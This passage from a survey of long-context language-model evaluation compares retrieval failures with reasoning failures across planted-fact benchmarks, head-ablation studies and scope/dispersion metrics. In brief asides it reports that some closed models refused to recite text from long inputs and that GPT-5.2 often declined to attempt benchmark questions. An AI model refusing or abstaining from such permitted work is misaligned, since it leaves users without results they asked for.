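The models trained on QuALITY gained more than 30 points from the second kind of excerpt, presumably because their training excerpts were chosen the same way and they learned the shortcut from them. Those trained only on RACE, which could not have learned it, gained 9 and 4 points. RoBERTa-base scored highest, despite being fairly weak in the ordinary tests. It did almost as well on the hard questions (77.7%) as on the full set, although people who skimmed the article had mostly got the hard ones wrong.

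The experiment could also err in the other direction, because a passage that resembles the answer may not be the only one the question needs, and 300 words is a small part of an article of about 5,000 tokens. The 15-point gap between the best model and people could therefore come from missing evidence as well as poor reasoning. The experiment does not give a usable estimate of *a* for QuALITY.

### When length hurts a model that has the evidence

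Giving a model only the gold evidence removes the search and makes the input much shorter. If the model reasons less well over long inputs, even after finding the right passage, part of the improvement will come from the shorter input.

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) kept the evidence fixed and added irrelevant text. They took problems that models already solved well in short form, put all the information at the start and the question at the end, and inserted up to 30,000 tokens of essays between them. The problems came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice exams) and HumanEval (programming). In a fourth task, the model received the values of 50 variables and had to add three of them.

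Du and colleagues checked whether the models could still find the information by asking them separately to recite it and the question exactly. They counted any difference as a failure. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B recited 970 of 1,000 MMLU problems perfectly, the same number as without the essays, but its accuracy on the same problems fell by 24.2%.

The essays might have distracted the models, so Du and colleagues replaced them with blank spaces, and accuracy still fell. In one example, 25,000 spaces followed the statement that x1 is 100, x2 equals x1 and x3 is x2 + 46. When asked for x3, the model worked out that x2 is 100, but three steps later it wrote that it did not have the value of x2 and could not answer.

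They then stopped the two open models from attending to the filler. The models could use only the information and the question, as in the short version, but these were further apart.

| Task | Llama, no filler (%) | Llama, 30,000 hidden tokens (%) | Mistral, no filler (%) | Mistral, 30,000 hidden tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of three variables | 97.0 | 47.0 | 66.0 | 32.0 |
| GSM8K | 86.1 | 66.5 | 64.5 | 49.4 |
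| MMLU | 62.8 | 41.7 | 53.8 | 42.0 |
| HumanEval | 57.3 | 7.3 | 34.8 | 26.9 |

Accuracy still fell, by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral, when the blank spaces came before both the information and the question. The two stayed together in this test, so the distance between them does not explain the drop either. Du and colleagues think the cause is a bias from training in how models handle positions far into a text.

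This means a is lower in a long document than in a short extract, and the formula for r counts the difference as a failure of search. Suppose a model finds the evidence 95% of the time, scores 90% with it in a short extract but only 70% in the full document, and scores 20% without it. Its ordinary score will be 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 20, or 67.5%. Using the short-extract score for a gives an r of (67.5 − 20) ÷ (90 − 20), or 0.68. The model would seem to miss the evidence about a third of the time, when it misses it only 5% of the time. LED's estimated r of about 0.5 on QASPER may be too low for the same reason.

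The size of the effect varies greatly between models. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points on GSM8K, about 3 on HumanEval, 1 on MMLU and none on the sums, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points on GSM8K. A Claude model lost 67.6 points on MMLU, but its remaining score of 14.6% was below the 25% it would get by guessing, which suggests that it often failed to choose an option at all rather than that it reasoned badly. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on LongBench Pro hardly fell with length, so the problem appears to be much smaller in stronger models than in Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, which are small models from 2024.

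The recitation test shows that a model can copy the information when asked, but not that it uses the information when solving the problem. Du and colleagues did not run the test on the closed models, because those models sometimes refused to recite from a long input.

Their remedy is to have the model recite the relevant text, then solve the problem in a new prompt that contains only the recited text. With 26,250 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's GSM8K score from 35.5% to 66.7%. They also tried it with GPT-4o on two question sets from RULER, a long-text benchmark. The first comes from SQuAD, where one passage is enough to answer a question, and the second from HotpotQA.

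| Input length (tokens) | SQuAD questions, direct | SQuAD questions, recite first | HotpotQA questions, direct | HotpotQA questions, recite first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 90.4 | 92.2 | 71.2 | 73.2 |
| 32,000 | 87.8 | 88.6 | 68.4 | 72.4 |
| 128,000 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 63.2 | 65.4 |

When GPT-4o answered directly, its score fell by 2 points on the SQuAD questions and 8 on the HotpotQA questions as the input grew from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Recitation helped more on the HotpotQA questions than on the SQuAD questions at five of the six lengths tested, but it did not stop the decline, and the two sets were still 23 points apart at 128,000 tokens. They were already 19 points apart at 4,000, so length explains only a small part of the gap.

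### Comparing each model with itself on short texts

Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *100-LongBench*, compare each model's scores on long texts with its own scores on short ones. They bury the article that a question is about among unrelated articles until the input reaches a chosen length. They also remove questions that a model can answer without any text, which lowers g. A model's base ability is its average score at 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens, and the measure of what it loses at a longer length is:

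LongScore = (score at that length − base ability) ÷ base ability

LongScore is the percentage change in a model's score from short texts to long ones, so a model that scores 60 on short texts and 45 at 64,000 tokens has a LongScore of −25%. Across eight types of task at lengths from 8,000 to 128,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-14B averaged 40.7 and Llama-3.1-8B averaged 36.3. Qwen's average was 31% below its short-text score of 59.1, while Llama's was 17% below its short-text score of 44.0. An ordinary average would rank Qwen higher because it is better at the tasks, even though Llama's score falls less as texts get longer.

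Two of the tasks roughly match the distinction between extractive and abstractive questions. One uses questions about a single document, from QASPER, NarrativeQA and similar datasets. The other mostly uses questions from datasets that combine facts from several documents, such as HotpotQA and MuSiQue. If combining facts became especially hard in a long text, models should lose more of their ability on the second task. At 128,000 tokens, eight models lost an average of about 40% of their base ability on each task. Four of them did relatively worse on the multi-document questions and four on the single-document ones.

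The result is noisy. For example, Llama-3.1-8B became 20% better at multi-document questions at 128,000 tokens, which is hard to believe. The single-document questions are also not all lookups, since many in QASPER need more than one paragraph. Still, on average, length does not appear to lower scores on one kind of question more than the other, as it did for GPT-4o on RULER.

Equal percentage losses also change the gap in points. If a model scores 80 on extractive questions and 50 on abstractive ones on short texts, and loses 40% of each, its scores fall to 48 and 30. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 18 although the model has become no better at abstractive questions.

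### Switching off the parts of a model that copy

Besides changing the input, researchers have looked inside models for the parts that find information in the document. Language models contain hundreds or thousands of attention heads, small components that select earlier tokens and use information from them to help predict the next word. Researchers can switch off particular heads and see which abilities get worse.

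Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that copy text from the input. They planted a sentence in a long text, asked the model for it, and recorded how often each head focused on the token the model was about to write. Only 3% to 6% of heads did this for at least a tenth of the planted tokens, and Wu and colleagues called them retrieval heads. When they switched off a few of the strongest, a model that should have recommended eating a sandwich in Dolores Park mentioned the sandwich but not the park. With all the retrieval heads off, the model still wrote a fluent answer, but it recommended the Golden Gate Bridge instead.

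They then tested Mistral-7B on extractive questions about news articles too recent for it to know. Switching off retrieval heads lowered F1 by 9.2% in one condition and 23.1% in another, while switching off other heads at random made no significant difference. This is direct evidence that extractive answers depend on copying, though the model kept most of its score.

Switching off the heads also clearly hurt the model on GSM8K, MMLU and MuSiQue when it reasoned step by step, but hardly mattered when it gave only the answer. When reasoning step by step, the model often overlooked important facts in the question and made others up. Wu and colleagues suggest that the short answers came from memory. This would mean that the answer-only score on MuSiQue came mostly without the help of the accompanying paragraphs, which its multi-hop questions are meant to require.

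But the model may have been using heads that the copying test missed. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (2025) notes that the test can overlook heads involved in paraphrasing or reasoning over a passage. Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, found such heads by measuring what each one contributes to the answer instead of where it attends. A head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" while making the model more likely to output "Yuki", the name of a character the text connects with the tower. The copying test would not count that head, because the token it attends to is not the token the model outputs.

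Gema and colleagues switched off 50 attention heads in Qwen3-8B, about 4% of the total, and tested the model on NoLiMa, a planted-fact test in which the model has to work out the answer from the meaning of the planted sentence. They scored answers by word overlap, from 0 to 1.

| Heads switched off | Score on NoLiMa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.401 |
| 50 chosen by the original copying test | 0.292 |
| 50 chosen by contribution to the answer | 0.000 |

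Switching off the heads in the last row also cut the model's MuSiQue score from 0.55 to 0.08, while switching off random heads changed it by no more than 0.05. The model could still recall facts from memory and do simple arithmetic, so it had mainly lost the ability to use the text. The copying test therefore missed some of the heads that Qwen3-8B needs to draw an answer from the meaning of a passage. The results were less consistent on two other model families, and the heads were chosen on texts of at most 5,000 tokens.

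Lin and colleagues found that the set of copying heads also changes from one word to the next. In Llama-3.1-8B, about 13 heads were copying at any one time, but 238 of the model's 1,024 copied at some point. Switching off the heads active at each moment hurt performance on planted facts far more than switching off the same number from a fixed list. The same was true on HotpotQA, where they counted a head as active if it focused on the supporting facts. Some of this is expected, since switching off the heads that are attending to the evidence comes close to removing the evidence. But it suggests that a model goes back to the text repeatedly while it writes. The formula with r and a assumes that the model finishes finding the evidence before it starts answering, which fits a RAG system much better than full-context reading.

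Switching off retrieval heads can greatly lower the scores of models that read page images. *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) reports a drop from 48.2% to 5.7% on one set of questions about long documents, and from 71.2% to 8.9% on a set about slides. On reasoning tests, the drop was larger when the model worked step by step. The paper suggests that reasoning in steps may require the model to check the source more often, or that the damage may have longer to build up in a longer response.

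The second explanation could account for a large difference. Suppose switching off some heads lowers the chance of a successful lookup from 98% to 90%. An answer that needs one lookup becomes 8 points less reliable, while the chance of getting ten lookups right falls from 82% (0.98¹⁰) to 35% (0.9¹⁰). The heads do the same job in both cases, so a larger drop in step-by-step reasoning is not evidence that they do any reasoning themselves.

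*Targeted Retrieval, Compact Representations* (2026) tested counting in long texts, which requires many lookups. Without step-by-step thinking, a Qwen and a Gemma model got 13% to 29% of final answers right on two tasks. Switching off heads had weak and inconsistent effects, partly because the scores had little room to fall. Step-by-step thinking made both models more accurate on both tasks. When the models listed items as they went on the category-counting task, Qwen picked the correct next item 95% of the time and Gemma 69%. Listing the items turns one abstractive question into a series of extractive ones, which a model good at lookups can answer. But at Gemma's rate, if errors are independent, a list of five items would be entirely correct only about 16% of the time (0.69⁵).

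## Experiments with facts planted in long texts

Researchers who write questions about a real novel or annual report can rarely be sure they have found every passage that helps answer them. If they plant the evidence themselves, they know exactly where it is. They can also keep the filler text the same and change one thing at a time, such as the number of facts a question needs or how closely its wording matches those facts.

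Suppose a researcher inserts two sentences at different points in 100,000 tokens of essays: "Mara keeps the ledger in the blue cabinet" and "The blue cabinet stands in the Lisbon office". One question asks where Mara keeps the ledger, and another asks which city the ledger is in. Both questions use the same document, both answers are short and copied from it, and a model can't know either from memory. If models do worse on the question about the city, the reason is unlikely to be the topic, the grading or the length of the text. But the comparison doesn't show whether a model overlooked the sentence about Lisbon or failed to connect it with the other one.

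### From one planted fact to several

By 2024, new models often scored perfectly on tests that require finding a single planted fact, as Kuratov, Bulatov and colleagues note in *BABILong* (2024).

*RULER* (Hsieh, Sun and colleagues, 2024) made the task harder and tested 17 models at lengths from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. Some of its 13 tasks add planted facts that resemble the right one, or require the model to find several facts at once. In another, statements such as X1 = 12345, X2 = X1 and X3 = X2 appear at different points in the text, and the model must list every variable with the value 12345. In others, the model must name the most common words in a long list, so it has to use almost all of the text.

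Nearly all the models found a single planted fact, but most did worse on the full set of tasks as the text grew. Between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens, GPT-4's average score fell from 96.6% to 81.2% and Llama 3.1 70B's from 96.5% to 66.6%. Gemini 1.5 Pro's fell by only about 2 points.

Hsieh and colleagues also changed one setting at a time for a single model, Yi-34B. Asking for eight facts instead of one lowered its score by about 15 points. Replacing all the filler with facts of the same form lowered its score by about 40 points at 256,000 tokens, although the question still needed only one of them. For this model, similar but irrelevant facts lowered the score more than having to find more facts did. A real annual report contains many such similar facts and may give dozens of revenue figures for different years and divisions.

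Kuratov and colleagues hid short statements in books and asked questions that require one, two or three of them. For example, answering "Where is the milk?" requires both "Mary got the milk there" and "Mary travelled to the hallway". Most models answered one-fact questions well only up to about 4,000 tokens, though Gemini 1.5 Pro did so up to 64,000. No model reached 85% on two-fact questions once the facts were inside a book, and the best scores on three-fact questions were below 80%.

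Much of this difference existed before the researchers added any filler. Given only the statements, the median model got 99% of one-fact questions right, 64% of two-fact questions and 38% of three-fact questions, so searching a long text can't explain that drop. However, the tasks also differ in the number of statements, with 2 to 10 for one-fact questions and 4 to 320 for three-fact questions, which gives the model more irrelevant events to track.

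### When the question shares no words with the fact

In *NoLiMa*, Modarressi, Deilamsalehy and colleagues (2025) built a planted-fact test from questions that depend on one sentence but still require an inference. In one, the model reads that a character is vegan and must answer which character cannot eat a fish dish. The planted sentence and the question share almost no words, so the model must use its knowledge that vegans don't eat fish to recognise the sentence as evidence.

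Some questions need two such steps. In one example, the text places Yuki's home next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is who has been to the state of Saxony. To answer it, a model has to use its general knowledge that the opera house is in Dresden and that Dresden is in Saxony, because the document gives neither fact.

The filler consists of extracts from books. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the 13 models.

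| Model | Short texts | 1,000 tokens | 8,000 tokens | 32,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.3 | 98.1 | 89.2 | 69.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 97.3 | 94.2 | 72.1 | 42.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 92.6 | 86.4 | 63.9 | 48.2 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 87.6 | 85.4 | 61.7 | 29.8 |

At 32,000 tokens, 11 of the 13 models scored less than half of what they had scored on short texts. The models' short-text scores show that they could make the inference. They could also find a sentence in a long text when the question repeated its key word. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, remained almost perfect on such questions at 32,000 tokens. But the models often failed to find a sentence when only an inference connected it to the question.

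Another variation supports this explanation. Modarressi and colleagues listed four character names in the question, including the correct one, which also appears in the planted sentence. The model still had to work out which of the four was the vegan, but it now had a word to search for, and its accuracy rose nearly to the short-text level. Guessing among four names explains only some of this gain.

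This makes it harder to separate failures to find evidence from failures of reasoning. Under the earlier formula, GPT-4o's scores imply that it found the evidence about 70% of the time at 32,000 tokens (69.7 ÷ 99.3, assuming it can't guess). The formula would count the whole loss as a failure to find evidence, even though the model failed to find it because doing so required reasoning. Experiments that supply the gold evidence have the same limitation. They remove both the search and the inference it requires, so the improvement makes finding the evidence look like the only problem.

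Reasoning at length before answering did not solve the problem for models of that period. On the ten hardest pairs of question and planted sentence, o1's score fell from 99.9% on short texts to 31.1% at 32,000 tokens. Reasoning doesn't easily help a model find a sentence it has missed, though the model could list things that would prevent someone from eating fish and then search the text for each of them.

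Small models still have this weakness. *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) reports results for two of them on NoLiMa and on a RULER task with ordinary one-passage questions. As the texts grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-7B fell from 86.4% to 77.0% on the RULER task and from 36.7% to 17.2% on NoLiMa. Qwen3-4B fell from 85.2% to 75.4% and from 30.6% to 4.0%. Both models lost about a tenth of their score on the RULER task and more than half on NoLiMa. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) uses another version of the test that also requires models to cite the planted sentence.

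### Adding steps

NoLiMa's extra steps rely on general knowledge. Other tests put the facts needed for every step in the document and vary how far apart those facts are or how many operations the model must perform.

To build *LongReason*, Ling, Liu and colleagues (2025) started with 794 short multiple-choice problems, including logic puzzles and mathematical word problems. They had GPT-4 separate each problem's background from its final question and rewrite the background as several independent passages, then placed these at random points among unrelated passages. Each problem therefore exists in its original form, as passages without filler, and as passages with filler at several lengths.

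| Model | Original problem (%) | Separate passages, no filler (%) | 8,000 tokens (%) | 128,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 90.4 | 84.1 | 77.8 | 78.8 |
| GPT-4o | 90.4 | 85.6 | 77.3 | 73.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 84.4 | 78.2 | 73.0 | 66.0 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 80.8 | 74.3 | 68.2 | 48.3 |

All four models lost 5 to 7 points when the facts moved into separate passages, before any filler was added. Faulty rewriting may explain some of this loss, although GPT-4 checked that each new version kept its meaning. Adding filler up to 8,000 tokens lowered scores by another 5 to 8 points. The models differed most between 8,000 and 128,000 tokens, where Llama lost 20 points and Gemini lost none. For the strongest models, then, adding filler up to 8,000 tokens lowered scores more than extending it to 128,000 did.

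Pan and Williams (2025), in *Context Is Not Comprehension*, hid nested arithmetic in stories of about 10,000 tokens. In a simple example, a model must add 1 and 2, then take the larger of the result and 4. In the story, one crate of parts arrives in the morning, two more come later, and an engineer calls the total the "Daily Cell Intake". A later passage compares the Daily Cell Intake with four. The number 3 never appears, so the model has to calculate it and remember it under that name. The real problems have up to eight operations, most of them on longer lists of numbers.

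| Model | Bare arithmetic (%) | Same arithmetic in a story (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 100.0 | 55.3 |
| o4-mini | 100.0 | 48.1 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 98.4 | 41.2 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93.7 | 25.1 |
| GPT-4.1 | 38.6 | 32.2 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro could do all the arithmetic but answered only 55% of the stories correctly. Its error rate per step may still have been low, because a model that gets each of eight operations right 93% of the time will get the final answer right only about 56% of the time (0.93⁸). GPT-4.1 lost just 6 points, but only because it already failed most of the arithmetic without the stories.

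The stories are short enough that most of these models could easily find a plainly worded fact in them. The models probably made errors in working out which sentences describe an operation and in keeping track of the results. Some stories may also be ambiguous, because language models wrote them and did most of the checking.

### One to four hops in novels

*NovelHopQA* (Gupta, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of extra steps without planting facts. The researchers took continuous excerpts from 83 novels and had GPT-4o write each question from one to four paragraphs of an excerpt. They started with a paragraph that mentions a central character, place or object, then added paragraphs that mention both it and something else from the earlier paragraphs. After each addition, GPT-4o rewrote the question to cover all the paragraphs so far. There are 1,000 questions for each number of paragraphs,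 or hops.

The table shows the average score of seven models, including o1, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

| Hops | Evidence paragraphs alone (%) | 64,000 tokens (%) | 128,000 tokens (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.2 | 86.4 | 81.7 |
| 2 | 93.8 | 79.5 | 73.5 |
| 3 | 93.5 | 77.1 | 72.0 |
| 4 | 93.2 | 73.8 | 68.9 |

With only the evidence paragraphs, the models did almost as well on four-hop questions as on one-hop questions. With 64,000 tokens of the novel, they scored nearly 13 points lower on the four-hop questions. Almost all of this gap in this dataset therefore comes from having to find and use the evidence paragraphs within a long text.

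Kuratov and colleagues found nearly the opposite with Mary and the milk, where the gap was large even without filler. The questions probably explain the difference. Tracking an object through a series of moves is hard even on a single page, while the questions GPT-4o wrote about a few paragraphs seem to have been easy for other models to answer when given those paragraphs. Before testing the longer excerpts, Gupta and colleagues also removed every question that any of the seven models had missed when given only the evidence. The remaining questions require only reasoning that all the models can do, so the long-text scores can reflect little of the difficulty that comes from reasoning.

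The scores also fell less than they would have if models had searched for each paragraph independently. A model with an 86.4% chance of finding each paragraph would then find all four about 56% of the time (0.864⁴), but the average four-hop score was 74%. Finding one paragraph may help a model find the others, because they all mention the same character, place or object. Some four-hop questions may also have shortcuts, although human reviewers judged that about 95% of them needed exactly four steps. The largest drop, 7 or 8 points, was between one-hop and two-hop questions.

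### Questions that need most of the text

In all these tests, most of the text is irrelevant to the question. In *Oolong*, Bertsch, Pratapa and colleagues (2025) wanted questions for which nearly every line matters. They filled the input with short items that are easy to classify, such as text messages that may be spam, each with a date and a user number. The questions ask which category is most common, how a particular user's messages differ, or whether the proportions changed after a certain date. The document doesn't give each item's category, so a model has to classify the items itself and then count them. The researchers wrote questions for inputs from 1,000 to 4 million tokens long.

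At 128,000 tokens, most models scored below 50%. To find out whether they were misclassifying the items or miscounting them, Bertsch and colleagues wrote the correct category next to each item. This raised the scores of four models by 0.8 to 10.9 points. The models mainly struggled to pick out the relevant items and add them up.

Some of the decline with length comes from the scoring rule. A numerical answer scores 0.75ᵈ, where d is the distance from the correct number. A model whose counts are always 1% too low will score 0.75 for answering 99 instead of 100, but only about 0.06 for answering 990 instead of 1,000 on a longer text, even though its relative accuracy is the same.

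Models also sometimes gave no answer. At 256,000 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro used up its output allowance on 64% of the questions before giving an answer, and Gemini 3 Pro did so on 45%. GPT-5.2 often declined to answer. It attempted only 32% of the questions and got 52.8% of those right, or about 17% of all the questions. GPT-5 was less accurate on the questions it attempted, at 44.5%, but it attempted 83% and so answered about 37% of all the questions correctly.

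Jain and Velingker (2026), in *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench*, used a simpler task to examine what makes a search hard. The model is given a list of about 26,000 random strings of letters (roughly 128,000 tokens) and has to find five neighbouring strings that are in alphabetical order. The answer is a span of the input and is easy to check once found. The table gives the percentage of correct answers with high reasoning effort.

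| Task | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the five ordered strings | 97 | 62 | 43 |
| Find the longest ordered run | 23 | 12 | 2 |
| Find the five, with eight near-misses spread through the list | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Find the five, with the near-misses grouped around them | 98 | 70 | 64 |

A near-miss is a run of five strings with one pair in the wrong order. Eight near-misses spread through the list reduced all three models' scores to almost zero, but the same eight did not lower scores when they were next to the answer. The models could therefore tell the right run from the near-misses, but had difficulty finding and checking candidates throughout the list. Asking for the longest run had a similar effect, because the model has to compare each run it finds with the longest so far.

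Whenever a model gave a wrong answer, even the first string was wrong, which confirms that it had not located the right run. However, Jain and Velingker limited each response to 16,000 tokens, and running out of tokens was the main cause of failure. When they raised the limit to 128,000 tokens, GPT-5.4 scored 92% on the basic task. Its score dropped to 10% when they used shorter strings and fit 60,000 of them into a text with the same number of tokens, so the number of places a model has to check can matter more than the length of the text.

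The answer is short, but a model may have to check most of the text to reach it, as with some of the "no" answers in QASPER. Finding the only clause in a contract that lacks an exception would pose the same problem.

### Scores of the newest models

Developers now often report results on two harder successors to the planted-fact test, MRCR and GraphWalks. In MRCR, the model reads a long conversation in which a user has asked for many pieces of writing, some of them several times. It must then reproduce a particular one, such as the second poem about a given topic. The survey *Long Context Benchmarks* (March 2026) uses OpenAI's version of MRCR as its main measure. The hardest setting has eight matching requests, so the model must find them all, or at least count to the right one.

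In 2025, Pan and Williams listed scores for this setting at only 8,000 tokens: 86.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 63.6% for o4-mini and 29.6% for GPT-4.1. By March 2026, GPT-5.4 could accept 1 million tokens, but its score declined beyond 256,000. According to the programmer Simon Willison, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since scored 100% on texts of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens and 96.3% on texts of 512,000 to 1 million. MRCR can therefore now do little to distinguish the best models, and simple planted-fact tests have been unable to distinguish them since 2024.

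GraphWalks gives the model a long list of connections between points in a network. In the "Parents" task, the model must name every point that leads directly to a given point. In the BFS (breadth-first search) task, it must name the points that can be reached from a starting point in a given number of steps. Both tasks require several facts from the list, but only BFS requires linking them in a chain. Scores run from 0 to 100 and measure the overlap between the model's list of points and the correct list.

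| Task and length | Claude Mythos 5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| BFS, 256,000 tokens | 91.1 | 85.9 |
| BFS, 1 million tokens | 79.4 | 68.1 |

Mythos 5 scored 97.5 on the Parents task at 1 million tokens, 18 points more than on BFS at the same length, according to Anthropic's own report on its models, as quoted by Agentpedia. Both tasks use the same type of text and scoring, so the gap is good evidence that steps that depend on one another are still harder than gathering facts in parallel, even for a very strong model. An early mistake also does more harm in BFS, because a model that misses one node can miss everything beyond it.

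Multi-step tasks at 1 million tokens therefore still separated leading models in mid-2026, when tests of simple retrieval no longer did. A high score on MRCR also doesn't guarantee a high score on other tests. GPT-5.2 did very well on MRCR, but Bertsch and colleagues were surprised to find that it did worse than GPT-5 on their counting questions. Their study and Jain and Velingker's tested only models older than GPT-6 Astra, so the low scores on those tests may already be out of date.

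### Whether planted facts resemble real evidence

The main objection to these tests, raised by Chen, Liu and colleagues when they built WildTrace, is that planted evidence may stand out from the surrounding text. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) likewise argues that such facts are easier to find and that the tests are a poor guide to real tasks. For its own test, readers of recent novels wrote pairs of nearly identical claims about a book, one true and one false. No open model beat chance at judging both claims in a pair correctly, though some scored well on planted-fact tests.

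Kuratov and colleagues acknowledge that a model can tell their planted statements apart from the book because the statements are short and similar to one another. They trained versions of GPT-2, a very small model from 2019, with added memory on these statements. The trained models far outperformed GPT-4 on the task and kept working on texts of millions of tokens. They had learned to pick out sentences of a certain kind, a narrow skill that is unlikely to make them better than GPT-4 at understanding a novel.

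In a broader comparison of more than 50 models, Yen and colleagues likewise found that simple planted-fact tests did not reliably predict scores on realistic tasks. Questions whose evidence was mixed with passages on related subjects predicted those scores better. *UNREAL* (2026) offers a likely reason. In its experiments on NoLiMa, the passage with the answer was always present, and the other passages were either random or those a search had ranked most relevant. The search results lowered scores more than the same number of random passages did, and the difference grew as the number of passages increased.

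Later designs address part of the objection. Ling and colleagues had a model rewrite the irrelevant passages in LongReason to match the style of the planted ones, and scores still fell as soon as they added filler. In MRCR, the right piece of writing and the wrong ones come from the same source, so a model can't identify the right one by its style. Gupta and colleagues planted nothing in the novels they used, and scores still fell as questions required more hops and as the text grew longer.

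Bertsch and colleagues made a more direct comparison by asking similar counting questions about their artificial lists and about transcripts of a long-running Dungeons & Dragons show, for which fans had recorded every dice roll and spell. At the same length, many models scored about the same on both. But DeepSeek R1 did better than o4-mini on the transcripts and worse than random guessing on the lists, where it often tried to label every item and ran out of space. Its score on the lists alone would have greatly understated how well it handled the transcripts.

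Artificial text can make a task easier or harder. Jain and Velingker repeated their search for ordered words in real documents of up to 365,000 tokens. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 61% in the real documents and 97% on the random strings. With near-misses spread through the text, it scored 49% in the real documents and 1% on the random strings. The two versions don't match exactly, because the real documents were often longer and the runs of words had different lengths. Still, a developer who used the random strings to predict the effect of near-misses in real documents would have expected a much larger loss than 12 points.

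## Measuring how much evidence a question needs and how it must be combined

Experiments that plant facts in a document can separately vary the number of facts, the distance between them and the number of steps needed to reach the answer. The label "abstractive" covers all three, so two abstractive questions can be hard for different reasons. Several research groups have therefore proposed measuring these properties for each question instead of sorting questions into extractive and abstractive.

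### Scope and dispersion

Goldman, Jacovi and colleagues (2024), in *Is It Really Long Context if All You Need Is Retrieval?*, object to grouping tests by input length alone. They argue that at any given length, difficulty also depends on scope, the minimum amount of information a question requires, and dispersion, how hard that information is to find.

Their examples are questions about the Wikipedia article on New York City. A question about the city's population has small scope and low dispersion, because one easily found snippet answers it. Counting the syllables in the article has very large scope, since every word matters, but low dispersion, since there is nothing to search for. Asking whether the mayor was elected before or after Hurricane Sandy requires snippets from at least two places, which raises the dispersion. Asking what makes the city prominent on the world stage has both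 large scope and high dispersion.

Dispersion in this sense depends on distance, but information is also harder to find if the wording obscures it or the document states it in fewer places. A single sentence can therefore have high dispersion, such as the one in NoLiMa that identifies a character as vegan when the question is about eating fish.

Goldman and colleagues placed existing tests on a chart of scope against dispersion and concluded that very few require a large amount of scattered information. They admit the placements are subjective. For example, they list QASPER among datasets of factual single-hop questions, although its annotators marked more than one paragraph as evidence for over half of the answerable questions with text-only evidence. They also concede that retrieval tasks remain useful, because many practical uses of long documents consist of finding one thing. They claim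 only that such tasks are the least informative about a model's ability to handle long text.

### Counting the parts of a text that a question needs

*ETHIC* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2024) measures scope as information coverage, the share of a text's chunks that might be necessary to answer a question. Each chunk has up to 512 tokens, and GPT-4o judges whether it might be necessary. By this measure, questions in three earlier benchmarks, LooGLE, Loong and InfiniteBench, need only 9.6%, 14.4% and 16.5% of the text on average.

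The tasks in ETHIC itself average 91.0%. In one, the model lists every character in a book or every legal reference in a set of cases. Each item is easy to look up, but there are many, and GPT-4o scored only 49.5 out of 100 on this task, while Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 69.1.

To test whether coverage makes a task harder, Lee and colleagues also wrote ordinary questions about the same texts. GPT-4o mini did consistently better on these than on the high-coverage tasks. But the high-coverage tasks require much longer answers, and models often got stuck repeating themselves. About 70% of the word sequences in GPT-4o mini's lists were repetitions, as were 91% of those in GPT-4o's. Some of the gap may therefore come from difficulty writing a long list rather than reading a long text, and Lee and colleagues did not separate the two.

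The measure has two other weaknesses. GPT-4o judged the chunks one at a time, so it could miss a chunk that matters only in combination with another. In the question about the recalled pump, the page that lists products by plant might look irrelevant on its own. The measure also counts a whole chunk even if only one sentence in it matters.

### Formulas for scope, dispersion and depth

Qin, Barker and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Context Length*, measure evidence by the token and add a third property, reasoning depth. Let L be the length of the document in tokens and S the number of tokens of evidence. Let H be the distance in tokens from the start of the first evidence passage to the end of the last. Then:

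- scope = S ÷ L
- dispersion = (H − S) ÷ (L − S)

Dispersion is the share of a document's irrelevant text that lies between the first and last evidence passages. It is 0 when the evidence is a single passage and 1 when the document begins and ends with evidence.

Suppose a 100,000-token report has two 50-token passages of evidence, starting at tokens 10,000 and 80,000. S is 100, so the scope is 100 ÷ 100,000, or 0.1%. The evidence stretches from token 10,000 to token 80,049, so H is 70,050 and dispersion is (70,050 − 100) ÷ (100,000 − 100), or about 0.70. ETHIC's measure would put coverage at about 1%, ten times the scope, because two of the report's 196 chunks contain evidence.

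Qin and colleagues measure reasoning depth by breaking the derivation of an answer into single steps, such as looking up a fact or comparing two values. Depth is the number of steps in the longest chain in which each step depends on the one before. One example asks whether the film *Bichunmoo* or *Musa* came out first. A reader can look up the two release years in either order, so both lookups are at depth one, and comparing the years brings the depth to two. If the two passages in the 100,000-token report give revenue for two years, the question of which year's revenue was higher also has a depth of two. A question about ten films would still have a depth of two, because the extra lookups don't depend on each other and so don't lengthen the longest chain.

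The table shows the measures for the four questions about the pump manufacturer, assuming that each of the report's 200 pages has 500 tokens and that each fact is in a 50-token passage at the top of its page.

| Question | Scope | Dispersion | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Revenue in 2024 | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
| (b) Plant that made the recalled pump | 0.1% | 0.41 | 2 |
| (c) Reason for closing the Harwick plant | 0.05% | 0 | 1 |
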